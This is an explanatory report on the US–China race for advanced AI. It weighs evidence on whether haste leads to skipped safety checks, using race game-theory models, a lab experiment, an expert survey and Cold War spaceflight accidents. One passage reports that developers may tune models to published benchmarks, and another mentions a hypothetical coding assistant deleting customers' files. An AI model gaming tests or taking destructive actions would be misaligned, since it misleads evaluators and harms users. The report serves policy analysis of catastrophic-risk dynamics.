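# The international race to develop advanced AI and the risk of harmful mistakes from hasty deployment

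## Who is competing, and why speed might cause mistakes

The AI race is a competition between states, or between companies based in them, to be the first to develop or deploy advanced artificial intelligence. The United States and China are the main competitors. For about a decade, researchers and officials have worried that haste will lead competitors to skip safety checks and put faulty systems into use, harming people. This worry is plausible, but people often repeat it as though it had already been proven. Testing it requires specifying who is racing, what they are racing for, and what would count as a mistake caused by the race.

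### The competitors

American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, lead in frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their Chinese rivals include technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Most of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, meaning they publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter the model. The leading American firms mostly keep their parameters private and sell access. Chinese developers also work with far fewer chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI.

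The most ambitious goal any competitor names is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly all fields. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so an official who uses the phrase may be referring to much less capable systems.

Other states mostly want a share of the technology and less dependence on the two leaders. In November 2025, Vladimir Putin called for Russian generative models, citing national sovereignty. Britain tests other countries' models and is home to Google DeepMind. France backs Mistral AI, Europe's best-known developer, and the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would mobilise €200 billion for AI investment. Israel's armed forces want to choose targets faster, and in 2023 they described Habsora, an AI system that proposes them. South Korea's government aims to make the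 country one of the top three AI powers. India approved a national mission in 2024 that subsidises computing power for domestic developers. The United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States in 2025 to build a vast data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

### Three competitions under one name

When politicians speak of "the AI race", they may mean the contest to build the most capable model, to spread AI through the economy, or to field it in the armed forces. A country can lead in one and trail in another, and each contest has a different kind of check against mistakes that haste could weaken.

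The competition to build more capable models puts at risk the safety evaluations that developers themselves run before release. The rankings track this competition, and most of the public argument is about it.

The economic contest may matter more in the long run. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine. He noted that during the industrial revolution, between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their national product per head, while Russia, which industrialised late, increased its own by 7 per cent. China's position in this contest is stronger than the capability rankings suggest. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. It also found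 that much of this use is hard to track. A hurried buyer might skip the product's security review.

Armed forces compete to put AI into service. The best-known American effort is Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to analyse imagery and find targets. It now runs on the Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir. Before a military or company puts a system into use, the system must pass formal trials known as test and evaluation. The military with the best model will not necessarily win this competition. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez in an October 2025 podcast interview that militaries gain most by working out how to use a technology, even if a rival has it first.

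People who confuse these contests may treat Chinese strength in talent, electricity, data or sales as a reason why American developers must not slow down at the frontier. Qian describes this as a "but China" bundle in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it, and spare power does not give Chinese developers the advanced chips they lack.

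### How far apart the models are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one index. Since 2023, every model at the top of that index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. At the end of November 2026, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Epoch put the gap at six to seven months, and listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47.

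Six to eight months is therefore a fair estimate, but some widely reported figures make the gap look much smaller. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 described the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by only 2.7 per cent in March. In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3 per cent, based on scores on the LiveBench benchmark of 81.1 for DeepSeek's newest model and 83.4 for Anthropic's best (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026).

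These figures conflict with Epoch's less than they seem to. A percentage compares two scores on the same day, while a lag in months measures how long ago the leader had the laggard's current score. If the best models have similar scores near the top of a test, a lead of several months may amount to two or three points.

The size of the gap also depends on which questions are used. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. He suspects that Chinese developers tailor their models to the published tests, perhaps without meaning to. A popular ranking showed a similar pattern after the firm Artificial Analysis rebuilt it in October 2026, giving 60 per cent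 of the weight to private tests or hidden answers. According to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), the top model's lead over the strongest open-weight one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also gives more weight to practical, multi-step tasks, so secrecy probably does not explain the whole increase.

These measures leave out unreleased models. Epoch dates a model from its public release, and American developers often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. It also estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work so closely, which they do partly through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

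An average can also hide differences between particular skills. British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the latest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Nor does a lag in months show which country's firms or armed forces use AI well.

### Whether this is an arms race

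In the strict sense, an arms race occurs when rivals rapidly increase their military spending or forces in response to each other. Scharre opens his 2021 article with the flat claim that no AI arms race exists, relying on a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. Wallace required abnormal growth in military spending by two or more nations at the same time, driven by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. The nations also had to have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. By Wallace's figures, military spending ordinarily grows 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race the growth exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

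Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about capability and interdependence, but the label fails the spending test. Bloomberg Government estimated American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Doubling that sum within a year would have increased the total budget by less than one per cent. By Scharre's 2025 interview with Rodriguez, the share had reached only about 1 per cent, and he preferred the phrase "adoption competition".

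Others think the term "arms race" is accurate, or soon will be. In 2015 prominent AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons that called a global arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pressed ahead with developing them. Will Roper, then chief acquisition officer of the US Air Force, wrote in 2020 of a "digital arms race with China". Neither gave a spending figure, but there is some case for using the term. Scharre himself notes that scholars disagree about the threshold for an arms race, and that some definitions have no clear one. AI systems can't be counted the way battleships can, so an AI build-up is hard to prove and equally hard to rule out. Private companies also pay for most AI development, so a military that buys their models gains capabilities whose development cost never appears in a defence budget. Scharre answers that most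 of this private money does not go into weapons. That was a good argument in 2021, but it becomes weaker as armed forces adopt the same general models that businesses use.

Scharre still seems to be right on the strict definition of an arms race, at least on the American figures, but his reason for worrying never depended on the label. He thinks states face a security dilemma, a term the political scientist Robert Jervis used for cases where the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. This creates two dangers. The first is that if an enemy's machines react faster than people can, a military may hand its own machines decisions it would rather leave to people. Scharre is willing to call this an arms race in speed, using the term in the looser sense that biologists do. The second is corner-cutting, which means shortening or skipping safety checks to field systems faster.

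Scharre expects corner-cutting partly because machine-learning systems fail in unfamiliar ways and the methods for testing them are immature. In 2019 the RAND Corporation judged the Pentagon's procedures "nowhere close" to ensuring the safety of AI applications. Armed forces also tolerate accidents to a degree that surprises civilians. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members, accounting for nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Militaries have strong reasons to want equipment that works, and Scharre expects that without a rival they would manage the risk more or less adequately, but fear of a rival could lead them to cut corners. Slow bureaucracy doesn't prevent this. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, yet production began before the first test flight.

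Scharre therefore advises governments to stop announcing an arms race, since the announcement gives other states a reason to hurry. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, a signed opinion article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review and not a government statement, Paraná (2026) makes a similar complaint and objects to the word "race" altogether. He argues that research and supply chains cross borders, so there are no self-contained national teams. He also thinks the metaphor serves American companies, which invoke China when they ask for investment and flexible rules. His most serious objection is that the metaphor is self-fulfilling, because if each side assumes that restraint lets the other pull ahead, acceleration looks rational to both. Beijing has an obvious interest in this argument, since it wants Washington to relax export controls. But Paraná concedes that the rivalry is real,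 and he describes nearly the same mechanism as Scharre.

### From rivalry to error

The claim that competition causes harmful mistakes is a chain of four steps:

1. Decision-makers see a rival as close.
2. Delay therefore looks costly to them.
3. They shorten or skip a check.
4. A fault that the check would have caught reaches use and does harm.

Plenty of evidence suggests that people see a rival as close. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world that month. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had slipped to ninth by mid-September. An official who changed policy in July would have acted on a ranking that lasted a few weeks. Qian doubts that better numbers would calm anyone. On a visit to Washington,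 Qian asked people how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

Influential figures in American AI also see delay as a threat to the country's lead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put that lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. In June 2026 he cited Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model and said that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down" (Chen and Soni, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Z.ai narrows gap with OpenAI and Anthropic*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants developers to slow down, but he too accepts that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead allows. Both men may overestimate how much delay would shrink the lead. A ChinaTalk article argues that if American companies held back their models for longer, Chinese companies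 would have less to copy, and the gap might barely change. The causal claim, however, depends on what decision-makers believe about delay.

Speeches and interviews about urgency are poor evidence that developers have skipped tests or made mistakes as a result. Researchers can use formal models to work out when a small lead gives the leader or a laggard an incentive to take more risk, but establishing whether anyone did so requires evidence from particular cases.

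A deployment error is a harmful failure of a system in use that adequate testing, data or human review would probably have prevented. This definition excludes intentional harm and failures that no reasonable check would have found, but it includes cases where the check existed only on paper. People tend to accept a machine's output without examining it enough, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and a reviewer who has only seconds to approve each result may not provide an effective check.

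Four questions separate a mistake that rivalry caused from one that merely happened during a rivalry:

- Did the decision-makers act because of a rival?
- Did they cut a check?
- Did the harm pass through the gap that this left?
- Would it have happened without the rival?

Scharre's main example shows why all four are necessary. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Its managers had planned 103 tests of a condition called vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift. Under schedule pressure, they ran only 33. In April 2000 an Osprey fell into that condition and 19 people died, very probably because of the missing tests. But the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and no foreign competitor appears in the account.

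The Osprey is good evidence that armed forces cut corners on new technology and that people die as a result. If anything, it is evidence against blaming rivalry, because the corners were cut without pressure from a rival. It is also hard to attribute an AI company's haste to foreign rivals, because the company competes with firms in its own country too. If OpenAI shortened a test to beat Anthropic to market, it might have done so even if Moonshot in Beijing didn't exist. Budgets, investors and wars already under way can also cause haste. Good evidence of a rival's influence would be a record from the time in which the people responsible gave the rival as their reason for dropping a particular check, or a comparable organisation that faced no such rival and kept the check.

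## A model and an experiment on racing and safety

Most formal models of AI races build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the paper calculates how much safety each would give up.

### How the 2013 model works

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first and wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect that risk, because their systems are never used.

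A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and regards a rival's safe AI as no better than a disaster if e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

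The easiest case to work through is the one in which all the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up has to make up the gap by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of almost s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about that much to it. If it stays behind, the leader wins, and the runner-up can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

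s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the runner-up to pass it. It therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the teams are bitter enemies (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. At e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 per cent. At e = 0.2, the leader takes every precaution and the risk is zero. The size of the lead matters just as much, because at e = 0.5, halving the lead to 0.1 raises the risk back to 80 per cent.

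This model already predicts that laggards take more risk than leaders. The runner-up must choose an even lower safety level than the leader to stay close enough to put pressure on it. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weaker ones also choose less safety. But when capabilities are public, the leader always wins, so the leader causes any disaster, and the laggard contributes only by pressuring the leader to take less care.

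### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, μ. With a high ceiling, skill decides most races and a team gains little by skimping on safety. With a low ceiling, skimping can decide the race. The authors give formulas for the risk of disaster under three assumptions about what the teams know. With enmity at its maximum and μ = 2, the formulas yield these risks:

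| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk. When capabilities are public, more competitors mean a smaller average gap between the top two teams, so the leader is less careful. When teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, each team expects to win less often as rivals are added. Since a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins, that recklessness becomes less likely to harm it. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

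The authors were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nobody's capabilities, including their own, because a team that learns its position may find a reason to cut corners. If teams know only their own capabilities, the winner cuts corners only when every team is weak. If they know everyone's, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often. When enmity and μ are both low, knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own, but total ignorance is never less safe than either.

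Taken literally, this is an argument against public rankings of American and Chinese models. Later work has cast more doubt on this part of the 2013 report than on any other.

### Does safety always cost speed?

The model isn't evidence that racing causes disasters, because most of that claim is among its assumptions. In the model, a team that takes fewer precautions always moves faster and always runs a greater risk. The calculations show how far teams would cut precautions under those assumptions.

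The weaker of these two assumptions is that precautions always slow a team down. If a company's coding assistant deletes customers' files, fixing the problem makes the product both safer and easier to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier developers' spending on safety is hard to separate from their spending on product quality, so for many types of accident, fierce competition should lead them to invest more in safety. It nevertheless concludes that they neglect research into rare catastrophes, because the benefits would come too late to help them in the current contest.

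The assumption therefore seems to fit some failures much better than others. Competition should discourage faults that paying customers notice quickly, but it offers much less protection against rare failures or those that hurt people who never bought the product. Failures of military AI fall largely into this last group, since the victims of a targeting error are not the supplier's customers.

In the model, each team also chooses its level of safety once and can't react to what the others do, all teams feel the same enmity, and the first AI decides the whole outcome. In practice, companies and armed forces release one system after another and can learn from failures that stop short of catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model could include uncertain information, unequal enmities and choices that unfold over time. Later researchers have added some of these features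 and got different results.

### When the competitors are states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models two states racing to use a dangerous technology. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by luck, so the laggard may catch up. In every period, a state can wait and learn more or use the technology at once. If it goes ahead, it chooses between the most powerful version it can build and a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning, but also carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt its rival as well.

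The laggard uses a risky version if enmity is high and it is fairly close behind. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to win even by being reckless, it doesn't use one unless it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace in which referees may catch cheats. Runners who are level have too much to lose by cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may see a short cut as the only chance of winning.

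This changes the advice that follows from the 2013 model, in which a tie is the worst position because the leader's safety falls to zero when its lead does. In the later model, a small gap between bitter rivals can be more dangerous than no gap, and the shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up. The leader may also deploy early to stop a desperate laggard from deploying something worse. Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six to eight months, but the theory alone can't settle whether this gap is the dangerous kind, because nobody has measured how much a Chinese developer would gain by skipping tests or how bitter the rivalry is on the model's scale.

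According to the same draft, safety research can increase the total risk. If engineers make a powerful system somewhat safer, a state that had been holding back may decide to use it. Economists call this risk compensation. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the danger, and states reach that level sooner when enmity is high. In this model, greater enmity either raises the risk of disaster or has no effect on it.

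### Whether self-interest could favour a pause

In the 2013 model a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. That is a strange thing to assume about an event that might kill everyone, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dropped it. In their model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The outcome depends on the size of the lead, the advantage that goes to the winner, uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and above all the cost that each state attaches to losing control of it. Four situations can arise:

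- In "Safe Harmony", catastrophe looks so costly that both states pause.
- In "Trust", each state would rather that both paused than that both raced, but fears pausing alone.
- In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, because it sees a small chance of overtaking.
- In "Preemption", both race, since each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe. This is most likely when the two are nearly level.

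In a simplified case, a state is sure to lose if it holds back, but if it races it has an 85 per cent chance of victory and a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If defeat is worth 0 and victory is worth 1, racing is the better choice unless the catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. A government would therefore stop if it expected human extinction but carry on if it expected a very expensive accident.

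The paper therefore shows that a moratorium can be rational, which is a useful reply to those who call it impossible in principle. Its case that a moratorium is becoming likely is much weaker. Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers, and infer from open letters and opinion polls that fear of catastrophe is growing. In one 2023 poll they cite, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. Such polls reveal little about what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe. Roussel and colleagues also say that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, and that self-interest may not be enough without a way to verify compliance. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that developers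 can build it safely.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion. According to the standard theory of investment, someone who faces a costly and irreversible mistake should wait. But a catastrophe that ruins everyone harms a state whether that state or its rival causes it. The loss therefore cancels out when the state compares moving with waiting, leaving only the fear that its rival will get there first.

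The disagreement is about whether one state's restraint makes catastrophe less likely. If the rival will build the dangerous system anyway, and just as carelessly, the expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether or not the state pauses, so pausing gains nothing. If a pause by one side makes catastrophe noticeably less likely, the reduction in expected loss can outweigh the prize. Racing looks most attractive to people who are sure that the other side will never slow down.

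Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that certainty in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. They argue that racing towards it serves nobody, including the likely winner, and that deterrence and cooperation can influence whether an opponent races at all. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American attempt to get there first could provoke China into racing.

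### When the competitors are companies

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Each would prefer that nobody raced, but dropping out doesn't stop the others. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

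*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that react to each other over time, choosing how fast to advance while safety research moves at its own steady pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. The firms race perpetually when the risk is low, but high enough risk rules this out. Under intermediate conditions, either racing or mutual restraint can last, and which one occurs can depend on what each firm expects of the other. Paraná's complaint about the race metaphor matters in this middle range, because talk of a race could help bring one about.

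The 2013 result on information also fails here. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities until release. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related model, suggests why. When the danger is high relative to profits, a firm wants to stop if, and only if, its rivals stop. If it can't observe them properly, the firms end up in a war of attrition. In the 2013 model a team makes a single choice, so it can use information about a rival only to decide how much to skimp on safety. A firm that can respond later can use the same information to hold back only if its rival does. Real developers release model after model, so the newer result is probably the better guide. If so, American companies make restraint harder by keeping their best models in-house for months.

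In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to quantify the effect of competition. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research, and research that makes its AI more capable.

| Case | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
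|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common speed rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then tuned the strength of competition until the model reproduced them for three racing companies. The table is therefore not a forecast. Only the differences between its rows are results, and they depend heavily on these inputs. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Companies under the rule would also devote only 0.06 per cent of their computing power to making AI models more capable, which is close to a halt.

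Some of the comparisons are still useful. If one company alone slows to the common-rule pace, its rivals slow only partly, and the industry gets 27 per cent of the benefit of a rule for everyone. If every company has to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond by racing harder, which is the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe. For the same reason, Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before under the White House accord of September 2026, which requires audits but doesn't limit speed.

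Unlike audits, openness could slow the companies to the common-rule pace, because none could get ahead if every company published all its capability research immediately. Gan admits that real companies publish late and leave much out. He also omits foreign competitors, who would receive the findings too, so the result is hard to apply to the contest between the United States and China.

These company models support the claim that competition can weaken safety, but they don't distinguish foreign rivals from domestic ones.

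### An experiment with paid volunteers

Theories about how competitors respond to each other need to be checked against how people behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other company.

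In every round both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, worth two pence. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each.

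Only the winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. These rules strongly reward occasional Unsafe choices. Under the 60 per cent maximum, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against a consistently Safe rival would win the whole prize instead of half, with a setback risk of about 7 per cent.

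From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time. The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour in the race. The researchers later added the group with a 10 per cent maximum, and its members chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time compared with 56 per cent in each of the other groups.

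Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. A participant who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option had an estimated 65 to 70 per cent chance of playing Unsafe if the rival had just done so, depending on the statistical model. In the type of analysis that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some groups to be more reckless overall than others, the chance was about 57 per cent and the effect narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players leaned towards Unsafe anyway.

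Despite the paper's title, the experiment gives weak support at best to the prediction that players who fall behind are more likely to choose Unsafe. The most favourable estimate applies to participants who were a full step behind after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. Being behind raised their chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to 57 per cent, which is barely significant (p = 0.048). The effect is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what each participant did in the first round (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead appear slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The estimate also reverses for participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival.

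The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people reckless, because every participant had a rival. A fair test would need a second group that faced the same choices without one. The unsafe option paid more in every round, whatever the rival did, so part of the 58 per cent may reflect interest in the money.

It is hard to generalize from these volunteers to governments. They played for a few pounds in a game that took perhaps 20 minutes. They could see their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk, while a government has to guess at most of this. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas a failed military system or a dangerous model can also harm the rival and bystanders. Governments also have to answer for accidents, and they have officials whose job is to object. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits and warn that their estimates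 don't isolate cause and effect. Han's funders include the Future of Life Institute.

The experiment does suggest a hypothesis worth testing in governments. If they behave at all like these participants, news that a rival has dropped a safety check should do more damage than news that the rival is ahead.

### What experts believe

Direct evidence on governments and companies is scarce, so some researchers have asked experts instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, a method in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise. The 272 participants rated 24 AI risks over the following five years, on the assumption that companies and governments would add no new safeguards.

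Competitive dynamics and AI with dangerous capabilities tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts saw a 16.6 per cent chance (95 per cent confidence interval: 12.0 to 21.6) that competitive dynamics would lead to catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Their estimate dropped to between 5 and 10 per cent when they assumed that companies and governments would adopt practical safeguards.

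Saeri and colleagues state that such figures summarise beliefs and are not measured frequencies. The survey's wording also limits its use as evidence that racing causes errors. It described competitive dynamics as a race among developers or states that increases "the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The experts had therefore already read that racing makes systems less safe when they estimated how much harm it would do.

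## Earlier races: Apollo 1, Soyuz 1 and the Soviet early-warning satellites

Experts' beliefs about racing can't replace records of what people did when they had a rival, and those records are now largely open for three Cold War cases. In early 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union, competing to reach the Moon, each had a fatal accident with a new spacecraft, less than three months apart. In 1983 Soviet early-warning satellites falsely reported an American missile attack.

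### The Apollo 1 fire

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first human into orbit, President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA planned the first crewed flight of its Apollo spacecraft for February 1967. On 27 January, during a rehearsal on the launch pad, fire broke out in the sealed cabin and killed Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee.

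The Apollo 204 Review Board, NASA's inquiry into the Apollo 1 fire, listed the causes in its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*. An electrical arc near the floor probably started the fire, though the board couldn't identify the source for certain. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, and there was combustible material close to the wiring. The crew couldn't open the inner hatch against the rising pressure, and toxic gases soon overcame them.

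The organisations responsible had not classed the test as hazardous, so no fire, rescue or medical teams were standing by. NASA and its contractor, North American Aviation, were supposed to complete and sign a list of conditions before the test but went ahead on an oral agreement. When the contractor delivered the spacecraft, 113 significant engineering changes were still outstanding, and engineers ordered hundreds more afterwards. The evening before the fire, staff received a 209-page revision of the test procedure. The board found that the revision left staff too little time to learn the procedure but did not contribute to the accident.

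The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) attributed the failure to overconfidence, although these details suggest a programme in a hurry. NASA had used pure oxygen in its Mercury and Gemini spacecraft for years without a disaster. Its officials believed they had removed every source of ignition, even though NASA had commissioned research on oxygen fires. The report also mentions a fire in an Air Force oxygen chamber in Texas that killed two airmen four days after the Apollo fire. This second fire suggests that people could underestimate the danger even when they were not preparing for a Moon landing.

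The best evidence that the schedule compromised safety comes from James Webb, the head of NASA. In November 1967 he told the committee that the redesigned capsule included improvements NASA had known about before the fire but could not have made "without major change in the whole schedule". One change he cited was the removal of combustible material, although it is unclear from his wording whether NASA had known how to do this before the fire.

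The committee defended the 1969 target as a tool for managing the programme and recommended that work continue, but insisted that safety come first. Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that NASA must not treat the date as fixed. They were also less sure than NASA that the contractor's earlier problems were irrelevant. A NASA team had severely criticised the company's management in December 1965, while this spacecraft was being built.

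Rivalry probably contributed to the Apollo 1 fire, because it led to a deadline that delayed known improvements. But the decisive mistake was failing to recognise that the test was dangerous, which seems to have come more from habit than from haste. The fire also happened during a test, so it was not strictly a deployment error.

### The loss of Soyuz 1

Soyuz 1 makes a stronger case against racing than Apollo 1. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* reconstructs the flight from diaries, memoirs and recordings of conversations between the cosmonaut and ground control. By early 1967 no Soviet cosmonaut had flown for almost two years, while NASA had completed ten crewed Gemini missions. Soviet planners wanted to respond with a spectacular flight in which two Soyuz craft would dock and two cosmonauts would spacewalk from one to the other.

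Soviet engineers had not yet flown a fully successful test of the Soyuz spacecraft. The first uncrewed Soyuz, in November 1966, failed to orient itself correctly for re-entry and was destroyed. In December, the second launch attempt ended in an explosion that destroyed the launch pad. In February 1967, the third craft came down in a lake with a hole burned in its heat shield. Although another uncrewed flight was the obvious next step, most of the engineers recommended going straight to a crewed mission. At least three senior people objected at different stages and were overruled in meetings.

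Vladimir Komarov took off alone on 23 April. One of the craft's two solar panels failed to open and two of the sensors for pointing the craft didn't work, so controllers cancelled the launch of the second Soyuz and ordered him to return. During the descent a small parachute should have pulled out the main one, but the main parachute stuck in its container. The reserve then tangled with the small parachute, which was still attached. The Space Review gives the speed at impact as 144 kilometres per hour.

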